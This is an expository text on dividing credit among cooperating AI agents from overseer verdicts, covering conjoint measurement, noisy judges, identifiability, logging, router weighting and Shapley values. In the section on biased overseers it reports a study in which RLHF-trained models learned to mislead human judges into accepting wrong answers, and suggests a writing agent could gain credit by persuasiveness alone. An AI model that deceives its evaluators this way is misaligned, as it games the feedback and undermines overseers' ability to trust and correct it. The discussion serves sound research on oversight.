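Since the scale is partly a matter of choice, it makes sense to ask what the ranking alone reveals. This is the subject of conjoint measurement, a theory that Gérard Debreu developed in economics in 1960 and Duncan Luce and John Tukey developed in psychology in 1964. It starts from an ordering of combinations and asks when the ordering can come from separate contributions. Here, a combination x consists of one option xᵢ for each agent i. The options can be versions of the agent, actions it might take, or simply being present or absent. In the additive model, x is at least as good as y exactly when

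s₁(x₁) + … + sₙ(xₙ) ≥ s₁(y₁) + … + sₙ(yₙ).

One necessary condition is independence. If two combinations share some options, replacing those options in both with the same alternatives must not change which combination is better, because the shared terms cancel. The following scores violate this condition.

| | Writer who follows the plan | Writer who improvises |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed plan | 90 | 50 |
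| Loose plan | 70 | 65 |

The detailed plan is better for the first writer and worse for the second, so no single score for each plan can be right in both columns. Bouyssou and Pirlot give the example of diners who want red wine with beef and white wine with fish. Many decision analysts blame such failures on a poor choice of attributes and would add one for how well the wine suits the food. Adding an attribute works for choosing a meal but helps less with assigning credit, because the fit between a plan and a writer is not a property of either agent alone.

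Independence is not sufficient. The next table, adapted from another of their examples, shows how an overseer ranked the reports of three planners and three writers from 9 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | Writer 1 | Writer 2 | Writer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner 1 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Planner 2 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Planner 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The planners keep the same order with every writer, and the writers keep the same order with every planner, with planner 1 and writer 1 the best, so independence holds. If some rescaling made the table additive, each team's score would be the sum of a planner score p and a writer score w. Planner 3 with writer 2 beats planner 2 with writer 3, so p₃ + w₂ > p₂ + w₃. Planner 2 with writer 1 beats planner 1 with writer 2, so p₂ + w₁ > p₁ + w₂. Adding the inequalities and cancelling p₂ and w₂ gives p₃ + w₁ > p₁ + w₃. But in the table, planner 1 with writer 3 (rank 6) beats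 planner 3 with writer 1 (rank 4). The table therefore violates double cancellation, the requirement that the third comparison agree with the first two, and no rescaling can make it additive even though independence holds.

Larger tables must satisfy further cancellation conditions, and no finite list of them covers tables of every size. In practice, a computer can turn each comparison into an inequality and check whether any set of scores satisfies them all. Real verdicts are noisy, so some violations will occur by chance. According to *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples*, small violations plausibly do little harm to many analyses, but estimates of interactions can be quite sensitive to a poor scale. Assigning credit to agents who depend on one another involves estimating interactions, so it can be sensitive in the same way.

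The team of planner (A), writer (B) and checker (C) is almost additive in this sense. Suppose the checker added 1 point to teams without a writer, scoring 1 alone and 11 with the planner. The eight teams would then rank, from worst to best, as none, C, A, AC, B, BC, AB and ABC. Giving the checker 1, the planner 2 and the writer 4 reproduces that order exactly, with totals from 0 to 7, so all the interaction in the original scores would be removable.

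The same ranking also fits scores of 1, 10 and 12, which give the writer a 52% share, and scores of 1, 2 and 100, which give the writer 97%. A ranking of a few combinations therefore doesn't determine the scores or the shares, even when it is additive.

Finer comparisons determine the sizes of the differences between scores. Bouyssou, Marchant and colleagues (2015), in *Modelling Preferences*, describe a student buying a sports car who says how much quicker the acceleration must be to justify paying €17,500 instead of €16,500. The answer is 0.3 seconds for a car that takes 29.5 seconds, but only 0.2 seconds for one that takes 28.9. Both improvements are worth €1,000 to the student, so they are equal steps on the student's scale for acceleration. Repeating the question adds more equal steps to the scale. With enough fine-grained options, the additive scores are fixed except for a common unit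 and a constant for each attribute.

To apply this method to agents, the developer would have to find the improvement in the writer that exactly makes up for a given downgrade of the planner, then repeat the search from there. Errors in early answers carry over to later ones, and decision analysts seldom use the method. The percentages in the Bradley-Terry model give the sizes of differences between team scores with less work, provided that the model describes the overseer well.

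### Allowing any increasing function

A weaker model drops the sum. David Krantz and colleagues introduced it in 1971 as the decomposable model, in which the value of a combination is

g(s₁(x₁), …, sₙ(xₙ)),

where g is any function that increases whenever one of the separate scores does. A slightly more general version requires only that g never falls. That is the form monotonic value factorization assumes, with the per-agent utilities as the separate scores. A developer can fit such a function to preferences between teams as well as to numerical rewards.

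Bouyssou and colleagues describe a rule that scores a result by its weakest part. The general version allows this rule, but the additive model excludes it. If the plan is worth 0.6, improving the writing from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the result from 0.5 to 0.6. But if the plan is worth 0.3, the same improvement leaves the result at 0.3.

| Model | What the ranking must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Sum of separate scores | Independence for every group of agents, and the cancellation conditions |
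| Increasing function of separate scores | If one option of an agent is better than another in some company, it is better in all company |
| Function that never falls | If one option is better in some company, it is never worse in any other, though it may be equal |

The last two rows describe acyclic rankings of finitely many combinations. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that the conditions are both necessary and sufficient for such rankings. The nine reports that violate double cancellation fit either model. The original scores of the planner, writer and checker fit only the model in the last row, because the checker makes no difference without a writer but raises the score with one.

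The extra freedom makes the separate scores less informative about credit. If we replace an agent's separate score s₁ with its cube and let g take the cube root first, the model's predictions stay the same, but the agent's scores are spaced differently. *Nontransitive Decomposable Conjoint Measurement* (Bouyssou and Pirlot, 2002) accordingly describes the uniqueness results for this model as much less powerful than those for the additive one. The separate scores can show which of an agent's options is best, which is what the agent needs to choose an action, but their sizes are not shares of the result.

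No increasing scale can remove a reversal, where one of an agent's options is better than another with some teammates and worse with others, and no function of this kind can represent one. The detailed plan is an example. An increasing scale preserves order, so 90 stays above 70 and 50 stays below 65. Wagenmakers and colleagues explain that when two agents have two options each, reversals are the only interactions that no rescaling removes, apart from borderline cases such as the idle checker. Larger tables can also fail to be additive by violating double cancellation, but only reversals rule out the monotonic model as well.

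### Noisy and biased overseers

People often disagree about which of two AI outputs is better. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* that the people who labelled their training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and that people in a separate group agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. If every comparison were equally hard, 72.6% agreement would mean that each person chooses the output that most people prefer about 84% of the time.

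Noise affects credit more than it affects scores, because a contribution is the difference between two uncertain numbers. Suppose individual verdicts vary around a team's average with a standard deviation of 15 points. With one verdict on each team, the error in the checker's leave-one-out contribution has a standard deviation of 21 points, which is larger than the contribution itself, 20 points. With 25 verdicts on each team, the error falls to about 4. Estimating how much the checker's contribution depends on the planner requires four team averages, so reaching the same precision takes twice as many verdicts per team.

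Careless answers to preference comparisons can also make agents appear to interact when they don't. Suppose two agents each add 1 to the Bradley-Terry score, with no interaction, and the overseer answers one comparison in five by tossing a coin. The win rate over the baseline falls from 73% to 68% for one agent, and from 88% to 80% for both together. The estimated score gaps are then 0.78 for one agent and 1.42 for both, and the agents look redundant because 1.42 is less than twice 0.78. More verdicts of the same quality would make these estimates more precise but would not correct the error.

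A bias that adds the same amount to every team's score cancels out when scores are compared, but one that favours what a particular agent does can distort that agent's credit. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24.1 percentage points on questions about a text and 18.3 on programming tasks, although the model had not become better at either. A writing agent trained on verdicts on a team's joint output could likewise gain credit by becoming more persuasive.

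A checker faces the opposite problem, because overseers often miss the defects it removes, as the 36 people supervising a programming agent did. If an overseer notices only half of the errors in an unchecked report, the planner and writer might score 80 instead of 70 without the checker, which cuts the checker's leave-one-out contribution from 20 to 10. Shapley shares still have to add up to 90, so the planner and writer gain whatever the checker loses, including credit for the checker's corrections of their own errors.

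## Which team verdicts are needed to tell agents apart

More verdicts reduce the noise in a team's score, but some questions about credit would stay open even if the overseer never made a mistake. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would leave only one possible value for it. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that scores alone do not identify what an agent contributed. In their example, two agents each write a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and the score is the number the system outputs. One system always outputs agent 1's number, and the other always outputs agent 2's. Both systems score 1 half the time, so you can't tell from the scores which system produced them, however many you collect. Yet agent 1 completely determines the score in the first system and has no effect on it in the second. Any formula that calculates credit from the scores alone would give agent 1 the same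 credit in both.

### When the outcome can show who deviated

In less extreme cases, the pattern of results can point to one agent. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin's *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (1994) gives a condition for this when players interact repeatedly and see only a shared outcome that depends partly on luck. If the outcome shows who broke an agreement, the others can punish that player alone. Otherwise, they have to punish everyone, which is the difficulty Holmström found in teams.

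The condition, pairwise identifiability, compares what two players could do to the outcome by deviating one at a time. For the planner (A), make a table with one row for each action it could take, giving the probability of each outcome while everyone else behaves as agreed. Call this table Π_A. Make a table Π_B for the writer (B) in the same way, and stack the two to get Π_AB. The rank of a table is the number of rows that remain after dropping every row that is a weighted sum of the others. The two players are pairwise identifiable if

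rank(Π_AB) = rank(Π_A) + rank(Π_B) − 1.

The formula subtracts 1 because both tables describe the agreed behaviour. When the condition holds, any deviation by the planner that affects the outcome has a different effect from every deviation by the writer.

Suppose a report passes 90% of the time when both agents do their jobs properly, 60% of the time when the planner slacks and 30% of the time when the writer slacks. The rates differ, but a writer who slacks half the time also brings the pass rate down to 60%. Each agent's table has rank 2, so the stacked table would need rank 3. A table with only two columns, pass and fail, can't have a rank above 2. A pass-or-fail verdict therefore never satisfies the condition for two agents whose slacking affects the pass rate. A third kind of verdict can be enough:

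| Behaviour | Good report | Badly organised | Badly written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both do their jobs | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Planner slacks | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Writer slacks | 50% | 10% | 40% |

The stacked table now has rank 3, and an overseer who sees too many badly organised reports has good reason to suspect the planner. The overseer needs more kinds of verdict when agents have more ways to deviate. If one agent has five possible actions and the other has four, and each action has a separate effect on the outcome, the overseer needs at least 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 kinds.

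This only works if the overseer already knows the percentages. Filling in the row for a slacking planner requires knowing which runs the planner slacked on, so somebody has to observe what the agents do or change it deliberately. The condition also assumes that only one agent deviates at a time.

### Recording what each agent wrote

In the example of the two number-writing agents, a log that pairs each score with the agents' outputs shows which system produced the scores. The score always equals agent 1's number in one system and is unrelated to that number in the other.

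For longer outputs, Ben-Gal and Tong train a critic to predict the score. On each run, the critic receives the request and the outputs of a randomly selected subset of agents. They prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough critic, the critic's prediction becomes the average score given the outputs it receives. The difference between two such averages is a contribution under retention, the rule that compares an agent's work with what it usually produces. The proof does not establish how many verdicts this takes.

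Logs of the full team identify retention contributions but not removal contributions. In the earlier example, the team averaged 96 with good plans and 84 with weak ones, and enough logged runs would show both averages. They would not show that the team scores 50 without a planner, because every logged run includes the planner.

Logs also can't show the effect of combinations that never occur. In another earlier example, a detailed plan scored 90 with a writer who followed it and 50 with one who improvised, while a loose plan scored 70 and 65. If a single writer follows every detailed plan and improvises on every loose one, the log contains only the 90 and the 65. From these, a developer can infer that a detailed plan raises the score by 25 points given how this writer reacts, but not that it would lower the score from 65 to 50 with a writer who always improvises. The developer would want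 to know that before replacing the writer.

A developer can learn more from a log by making assumptions. In *COSAC*, Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) study agents that act in a fixed order. They assume that each action an agent can take has a number, and that the expected score is the sum of the numbers for the actions taken. A single regression on a batch of logged runs estimates all the numbers. The data don't determine the overall level of each agent's numbers, because adding 5 to all the planner's numbers and subtracting 5 from all the writer's leaves every predicted score the same. The method uses only the differences between one agent's actions, which such shifts don't change.

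An agent's credit then has two parts. The direct part is the regression's number for the action it took minus the average over the actions it might have taken. The indirect part comes from how its action changed what later agents did. To estimate this part, the method samples new responses from the later agents and scores them with the regression's numbers, so no further verdicts are needed. If the writer always reacts to a plan in the same way, the regression can't separate the two parts of the planner's credit, but their sum is still about right.

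The bias in these credits depends on how far the true scores are from a sum, and it disappears if the additive model fits exactly. Deshmukh and colleagues also add terms for pairs of agents, which let the method assign credit in a game where the effect of one agent's choice depends entirely on the other's. When they trained teams of language models on science questions, their method's training regret (the shortfall from the best possible score) was 17% lower than that of the best comparable method. On programming tasks, it was 61% lower than that of a method that gives every agent the team's reward. These results support using the credits as training signals, but they are weaker evidence that the credits measure contribution accurately, since a training signal can work well without doing so.

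### Additive teams and the rank condition

If the developer records only who took part in each run, the overseer has to judge different teams. Bonhomme works out which teams are needed when each worker adds a fixed amount to the output of any team. In an example with five workers, two sometimes work alone and the other three appear only in teams. The scores in this example are invented.

| Team | Score |
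|---|---|
| Worker 3 | 20 |
| Worker 5 | 10 |
| Workers 3 and 4 | 50 |
| Workers 2, 4 and 5 | 80 |
| Workers 1 and 2 | 55 |

Worker 3 contributes 20 and worker 5 contributes 10. Workers 3 and 4 scored 50 together, so worker 4 contributes 30. Workers 2, 4 and 5 scored 80 together, so worker 2 contributes 40, which means worker 1 contributes 15.

In general, the data identify a worker's contribution if some weighted sum of the team scores cancels everyone else and leaves that worker counted once. For worker 1, that sum is

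α₁ = Y₁₂ − Y₂₄₅ + Y₃₄ − Y₃ + Y₅ = 55 − 80 + 50 − 20 + 10 = 15,

where α₁ is worker 1's contribution and Y₁₂ is the score of workers 1 and 2. To check all the workers at once, write a matrix A with a row for each team and a column for each worker, and put a 1 wherever the worker belongs to the team and a 0 everywhere else. The scores identify every contribution if the rank of A equals the number of workers.

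A contribution can be identifiable and still be estimated imprecisely. Worker 3's contribution is estimated from one score, but worker 1's estimate combines five scores and accumulates the errors in all of them. If a single verdict has a standard deviation of 15 points, one verdict on each team gives a standard error of 15 points for worker 3 and about 34 for worker 1.

The rank condition fails when two workers always appear together, because their columns in the matrix are identical. The scores then determine only the sum of their contributions. Replacing one team member with another shows the difference between their contributions, but not how much either contributes. Sports analysts use such differences in "plus-minus" ratings, which credit players with how the team does while they are on the field.

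AI teams often have fixed roles, which causes a similar problem. If every team consists of one planner and one writer, adding 10 to every planner's contribution and subtracting 10 from every writer's leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The overseer can therefore compare agents within a role but not across roles, however many pairs there are. To compare a planner with a writer, the overseer needs verdicts on some team that lacks one of the roles. Comparisons within a role also require enough mixing of partners. If two planners work only with writers 1 and 2, and two others work only with writers 3 and 4, the overseer can't compare planners or writers across the two groups.

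### What happened with economists and inventors

Bonhomme applied the method to 6,509 economists and the 41,150 articles they wrote between 1995 and 1999, scoring each article by the quality of its journal. The model allowed a different multiplier for each team size, and the estimates were far from 1. Two co-authors produced articles that were, on average, only 34% better than those they would have written alone, whereas simple addition would make them 100% better. For inventors, whose patents were scored by citations from later patents, a second inventor added 8%.

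Contributions did not simply add up within teams of two either. Bonhomme sorted the economists into four types by estimated productivity. On average, two economists of the most productive type scored 23.3, and two of the next type scored 3.8. If contributions added up, a pair with one of each would score about 13.6, halfway between, but these mixed pairs scored 10.1. Among inventors, the same-type pairs scored 113.0 and 27.3, so mixed pairs would score 70.1 if contributions added up, but they scored 53.3. In both groups, the most productive people gained most from working with one another.

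These interactions explained only about 1.5 to 2.5% of the variation in scores for economists and 5 to 8% for inventors. An additive model can therefore predict most scores almost as well as a more flexible one and still be badly wrong about particular pairs. The evidence is firmer for economists, because the inventors' share fell below 1% when Bonhomme also modelled how inventors chose their partners.

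The choice of partners matters because the method assumes that team formation is unrelated to shocks, which are anything other than the members that makes a particular result better or worse. The assumption can hold even if good workers seek each other out, but it fails if they team up because they know in advance that a project will go well. Routers for AI agents can easily break it. Suppose a checker always adds 20 points, but the router uses it only for hard requests, on which any team scores 30 points lower. Teams with the checker will then average 10 points less than teams without it, so the checker will appear to lower scores.

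Chance assignment removes this problem. *Heterogeneous Complementarity and Team Design* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adapted Bonhomme's method to 484 estate agents in Beijing, whose firm assigned them to sales largely according to who was free when an owner came in. The agents who did best alone were not the best partners, and pairing two of them did not make the best team. Agents with moderate results alone often did better in pairs, especially with one another. According to the model, regrouping the existing agents by type would raise the expected number of successful deals by about 26.6%. If each agent added a fixed amount, as additive scores assume, moving agents between teams of the same size would not change the total.

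### Three agents and the number of unknowns

An additive model can fit perfectly and still be wrong, as the example of the planner (A), writer (B) and checker (C) shows. The pairs score 70 (A and B), 10 (A and C) and 50 (B and C). These pairs satisfy the rank condition, so their scores identify a contribution for each agent. The scores sum to 130, which counts each agent twice, so the three contributions total 65. Subtracting each pair's score from 65 gives the contribution of the agent not in that pair, so A = 15, B = 55 and C = −5.

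These numbers reproduce all three pair scores exactly, so nothing in the data suggests a problem. But they imply a score of 65 for the full team, which scores 90, and they make the checker look harmful although it adds 20 points to that team. An overseer who judges only as many teams as there are unknowns can't discover such an error, because every test for interaction needs at least one extra team.

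Allowing for interaction adds unknowns quickly. If agents also interact in pairs, each pair adds one unknown. If larger groups can interact in any way, every nonempty team has its own unknown, for a total of 2ⁿ − 1 with n agents.

| Number of agents | Additive | With pairs | In general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,048,575 |

Adding pair terms would improve the prediction for the full three-agent team, but the predicted score would still be 80 rather than 90, because 10 of the team's points need all three agents.

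With 25 verdicts per team at five minutes each, an overseer would need about 2,100 hours to judge all 1,023 teams of ten agents. Many questions need far fewer teams. To find out which agents it could drop, a developer needs verdicts on only the full team and the ten teams with one agent missing, which would take about 23 hours. The Shapley value depends on every team, so developers usually estimate it from a sample.

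### Reshuffling teams at random

In *Team Players*, Weidmann and Deming (2021) randomly reassigned people to different teams to measure what each person contributes beyond their own skill at the task. Participants were first tested individually on memory, pattern recognition and finding the highest value of a hidden function, then did similar tasks in teams of three. Each team had one person drawn at random from each third of that session's participants, ranked by individual score. Most people worked in four teams, and the final analysis covered 255 people and 343 teams.

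Weidmann and Deming predicted each team's score from its members' individual scores and recorded how far the team scored above or below that prediction. A single random assignment would not have been enough, because when a team beats its prediction once, any of the three members could be responsible, or the three might have worked well together. If teams keep beating their predictions when one particular person joins, that person is the likely cause.

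People did differ in how good they were as team players. Having a member one standard deviation better as a team player raised a team's score by 0.13 standard deviations, about 65% as much as the same increase in individual skill at the task. However, four teams per person were too few to estimate any one person's effect well, so the main result is how much people differ, not who is best. The estimates were also tested on a new code-breaking task, which 85 teams attempted. Teams whose members had higher average estimates as team players did somewhat better, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.185).

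Developers can reshuffle AI agents far more often than researchers can reshuffle people, and agents that start each run afresh don't grow used to their partners. But the overseer's time is still limited, and reshuffling requires several agents that can fill the same role. When agents interact, a comparison between them is correct for the mix of partners available, but a different mix can reverse it. In the earlier example, the detailed plan averages 70 and the loose plan 67.5 when half the writers follow plans and half improvise. If 80% improvise, the detailed plan averages 58 and the loose plan 66.

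Seeing agents in several groups also helps with the related problem of inferring what agents want from their behaviour. In a single group, it can be hard to separate what an agent wants for itself from what it does for others. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) prove that seeing each agent in two groups can resolve this ambiguity, up to a constant, if its partners in the two groups behave differently enough, which is again a rank condition. With one spare agent, three groups can be enough. Their method needs records of behaviour, which an overseer with only joint verdicts doesn't have.

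### Knocking agents out

A developer with only one agent for each role can still run the system without some of the agents. This measures the value of the smaller teams directly, without assuming how contributions combine. The values still depend on what the remaining agents receive in place of the missing work.

Suppose the overseer can give 80 verdicts on teams drawn from the planner, the writer and the checker, and each verdict has a standard deviation of 15 points. If the overseer judges the full team and the three teams with one agent missing 20 times each, each leave-one-out contribution has an error of about 4.7 points. If the overseer instead judges all eight possible teams, including the empty one, 10 times each, every agent is on the team for half of the verdicts. Every verdict then helps to estimate every agent's average effect, and the error falls to about 3.4 points.

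But the two designs measure different things. The planner adds 40 points to the full team, but its average over all the teams it could join is 22.5, compared with 57.5 for the writer and 7.5 for the checker. The four-team design is better for deciding which agent to drop, despite its larger error, because it measures how much the full team would lose without each agent.

Knock-outs in a live product would leave some users with reports written without a plan or a check. A developer could instead run them on past requests and pay people to judge the results, as long as those people judge roughly as the users would.

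### Replaying a run with one message changed

Chen and colleagues replay runs with one message changed, and they distinguish three situations. If the developer has recorded every relevant input, including search results, stored memories and routing decisions, restoring them makes the replay exact. If part of the system is random, the replay can draw that part afresh, which adds noise but no bias. If something relevant is neither recorded nor redrawn, the replay isn't guaranteed to be exact or unbiased. For example, if a plan led an agent to send an email, restoring the text of the log doesn't unsend the email.

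The noise depends on how many replays each decision gets. With n alternative messages and B replays shared equally among them, the variance of the noise in one message's credit is

σ²n² / (B(n − 1)),

where σ² is the variance of the score when the message stays the same. The formula has no term for the number of agents, but a larger team usually means more decisions to share the same total. With 8 replays per request and five decisions, there are fewer than two for each, and a comparison needs at least two alternatives.

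In a chain of two agents, Chen and colleagues ranked alternative messages using four replays of each and compared these rankings with more accurate ones based on 16 replays. The rank correlation was 0.69, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Rankings from two separate sets of 16 replays correlated at only 0.73, so there was little room to do better. A critic trained on the same runs reached 0.29. Training a two-agent team with these replay-based credits raised its score on a mathematics test by 8.28 points more than the stronger of two comparison methods did.

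Replays are practical when a program can grade the results, as it can for mathematics problems with known answers, but a human overseer has to give a new verdict on every replay. If σ is 15 points, judging four replays of each of four plans takes 16 verdicts and leaves an error of about 8.7 points in each plan's credit. A good plan in the earlier example is only 6 points better than the planner's average, so 16 verdicts on one request would often fail to show that it was good.

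### Weighting by the router's probabilities

When a router picks one answer from several, its randomness can take the place of an experiment. Suppose a router handles 100 easy and 100 hard requests, and picks agent 2's answer for 50 of the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones. If 45 of those easy answers and 4 of the hard ones are right, agent 2 scores 49 out of 60, or 82%. This overstates its accuracy on all 200 requests, because most of the answers the router picked from agent 2 were to easy requests.

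Propensity weighting corrects this by dividing each verdict by the probability that the router would pick that answer. Each easy answer counts twice and each hard answer ten times, so agent 2's total is 45 × 2 + 4 × 10 = 130 right out of 200, or 65%, which is its expected score if it answered every request. By repeating the calculation for every agent, a developer can work out how the router would do with any one of them removed.

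Ben-Gal and Tong prove that this identifies the removal contributions of routed agents without any extra runs. The router must have some chance of picking each answer, and the developer must know those chances. The router's picking an answer must also not change the score that answer would get, which fails if the router has information about an answer's quality that the log leaves out. A router that always picks its favourite gives the other answers no chance, but making a small share of its choices at random would fix this.

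Small probabilities make the estimates noisy. If the router picks an agent's answer 2% of the time, each verdict on it counts 50 times, so one lucky answer can change the estimate a great deal. Ben-Gal and Tong measured this noise while training three agents to solve mathematics problems. Their method started from a model's predictions and applied the weights only to the prediction errors, which normally reduces the noise. Early in training, updates based on the estimated contributions were 1.9 times as noisy as updates based on the team's reward. Later, when the router had become more confident, they were 15 times as noisy. Updates based on the exact contributions, which Ben-Gal and Tong could calculate by grading every answer, were much less noisy than those based on the team's reward throughout training.

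Replacing the division with a prediction reduced the noise. The result was still a valid training signal, less noisy than the team's reward, but it was no longer an unbiased estimate of each agent's contribution. A developer who wants that estimate has to keep the division and make sure that no probability gets too small.

### Which comparisons preference data must include

The same question arises when the overseer compares pairs of runs and the developer has to learn good behaviour from an existing collection of comparisons, without new runs. In *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) study which runs the collection has to cover for the developer to learn a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

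Earlier work had shown that for a single agent, it is enough for the data to cover the best policy. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is not enough for several agents, because confirming an equilibrium requires knowing what would happen if an agent did something else. They also prove that it is sufficient for the data to cover every deviation by a single agent while the others stay at the equilibrium, even if it omits cases where several agents deviate at once. The proof assumes that rewards are linear in known features of the situation and that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Its algorithm would be too slow in practice, so the experiments use a different one.

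In those experiments, simulated preferences took the place of human ones. The clearest support comes from Overcooked, a cooking game for two agents. All the collections were the same size:

| Runs in the collection | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 3 | 7 |
| Experts, plus agents acting at random | 35 | 55 |
| The same, plus runs pairing an expert with a weaker agent | 222 | 27 |
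| The same, plus runs by two weaker agents | 239 | 4 |

Most of the improvement came from adding runs where only one agent was weaker. The results were less clear in three simpler games. In a game where agents spread out to cover landmarks, all four collections did about equally well. In another, where each agent had to guide its partner to a target, expert runs alone did badly, but adding random behaviour was enough to fix this. In a chasing game, adding expert runs helped more than adding variety.

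These theorems do not solve the overseer's problem, because they assume data that records, for every pair of runs, which one was better for each agent. An overseer of a planner, a writer and a checker gives one preference for all three. If the agents share the overseer's goal, that preference could presumably serve as the signal for each of them, and the single-agent deviations would still be the important runs to include. The developer would then learn policies that no agent could improve alone, but would still have to divide the credit for the result among the agents separately.

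## Dividing credit by the Shapley axioms

The planner (A), the writer (B) and the checker (C) score 90 together, but their leave-one-out contributions add up to 140, so dividing the 90 requires some further principle. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley started from conditions that a fair division should meet, and showed that only one division meets them all. Balkanski, Syed and Vassilvitskii (2017), in *Statistical Cost Sharing*, state four such conditions for sharing a cost, and they work equally well for sharing a score:

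- Balance: the shares add up to the full team's value.
- Symmetry: two agents get equal shares if each adds the same amount to every team that contains neither of them.
- Zero element: an agent that never changes any team's value gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the score is the sum of two scores, such as a mark for content and a mark for style, each agent's share of the sum is the sum of its shares of the two.

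Balance assumes that the empty team is worth 0, so any baseline score has to be subtracted first.

### Why only one division meets all four

Any table of team values can be split into blocks of points, each earned by the teams that contain a particular group of agents. Suppose a task consisted only of the 20 points that need both the planner and the writer. The checker never affects the score, so it gets nothing. The planner and the writer are interchangeable, so they get equal shares. These must add up to 20, so each gets 10. The same reasoning determines how to divide every block, and by additivity, each agent's total credit is the sum of its shares.

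| Points | Agents needed | Planner | Writer | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | planner | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | writer | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 20 | planner and writer | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | writer and checker | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | all three | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 90 | total | 23.3 | 58.3 | 8.3 |

Blocks can be negative when agents duplicate one another. If two agents each score 50 alone and 50 together, the blocks are 50 for each agent and −50 for the pair, so each agent gets 50 − 25 = 25.

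So at most one rule can meet all four conditions. Averaging each agent's marginal contributions over every order in which the team could assemble does meet them, and it gives the same shares:

| Order of joining | Planner adds | Writer adds | Checker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 80 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 80 | 0 |
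| C, B, A | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| Average | 23.3 | 58.3 | 8.3 |

An agent's marginal contribution depends on who joined before it but not on the order in which they joined, so we can group the orders by the set S of agents that come first. For n agents, the Shapley value of agent i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over every team S without i.

As *Compositional RL* (2026) explains, the fraction is the proportion of the n! orders in which all members of S come before i and all other agents come after i. With three agents, it is 1/3 when i joins nobody, 1/6 for each possible single partner, and 1/3 when i joins both others.

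### The dispute over additivity

The other three conditions allow many divisions. One is to share the score equally among all the agents that ever affect it, which gives the planner, writer and checker 30 each. Additivity excludes this division, but it is the hardest of the four conditions to defend as a principle of fairness, because it ties the credit for one task to the credit for others. An overseer who cares about a single task may see no reason to accept that.

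Neyman (1989) answers much of this objection in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*. He shows that the conditions need to hold only for value tables that come from the task itself. These are the tables in which some agents' participation stops counting, and the sums and differences of such tables.

In 1985 the economist Peyton Young replaced both additivity and the zero-element condition with monotonicity. This requires that if a task changes so that an agent adds at least as much to every team as it did before, its share must not fall. Only the Shapley value satisfies monotonicity, balance and symmetry together. Equal division violates monotonicity. Suppose the writer now adds 30 points less to every team, so that the full team scores 60. The planner adds as much to each team as before, but equal division cuts its share from 30 to 20.

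Young's monotonicity has little to do with monotonic value factorization, despite the similar names. Young's condition concerns how an agent's share changes when the table of team values changes, while the factorization concerns a team's predicted value, not fair shares.

Young's condition also differs from performance monotonicity, the property of blame that the Shapley value lacks. In the two-agent example of blame, agent 1's blame rose from 1 to 1.1 even though its behaviour improved. Young's condition doesn't cover this case, because agent 1's marginal contribution to the shortfall fell from 2 to 1.1 when it was counted first but rose from 0 to 1.1 when it was counted after agent 2.

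### Estimating the shares from a limited set of verdicts

Balkanski and colleagues study what can be learned about the Shapley value from a limited sample of teams and their values. One of their examples is battery use by phone apps. When two apps need the phone's location at the same moment, the GPS is needed only once, so they share the battery power it uses. Nobody can find out what yesterday's battery use would have been with different apps running.

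An overseer who can choose the teams should first draw a team size, with every size from 0 to n equally likely, and then pick a random team of that size. To estimate an agent's share, the overseer averages the scores of the teams that include it at each size, then takes the mean of those averages. The overseer does the same for the teams without the agent and subtracts the second mean from the first. For the planner, the averages with it are 10, 40 and 90, with a mean of 46.7, and the averages without it are 0, 20 and 50, with a mean of 23.3. The difference is 23.3, the planner's Shapley value.

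Tossing a coin for each agent produces mostly middle-sized teams, although it seems simpler than drawing the team's size first. With 20 agents, only about 1% of coin-toss teams have at most four members or at least sixteen, compared with 48% of teams whose size is drawn first.

In the example, comparing the average score with and without each agent over all eight teams gave 22.5 for the planner, 57.5 for the writer and 7.5 for the checker, a total of 87.5 rather than 90. This method weights each of an agent's four marginal contributions by 1/4, so the two cases where the agent joins one other agent count for half of the total instead of a third. With three agents, the correct weights are easy to apply afterwards. With ten verdicts per team and the same standard deviation of 15 points, each Shapley value then has an error of about 3.5 points. With 20 agents, a coin-toss sample contains too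 few very small and very large teams for reweighting to work well.

If returns diminish mildly, the with-minus-without average can be scaled to estimate the Shapley value within a guaranteed factor. This requires that no agent ever lowers a team's value, that an agent adds no more to a team than to a smaller part of that team, and that it adds to the full team at least a fraction 1 − κ of what it is worth alone. Balkanski and colleagues multiply the average by (2 − κ) / (2√(1 − κ)). Given enough verdicts, the result is between √(1 − κ) and 1/√(1 − κ) times the Shapley value, apart from an arbitrarily small error. For example, if every agent adds to the full team at least 64% of what it is worth alone, κ is 0.36, the multiplier is 1.025, and the estimate is between 80% and 125% of the Shapley value. They also prove that no method can achieve a better guaranteed factor from a manageable number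 of coin-toss teams. The guarantee doesn't cover the planner, the writer and the checker, because they add more to larger teams.

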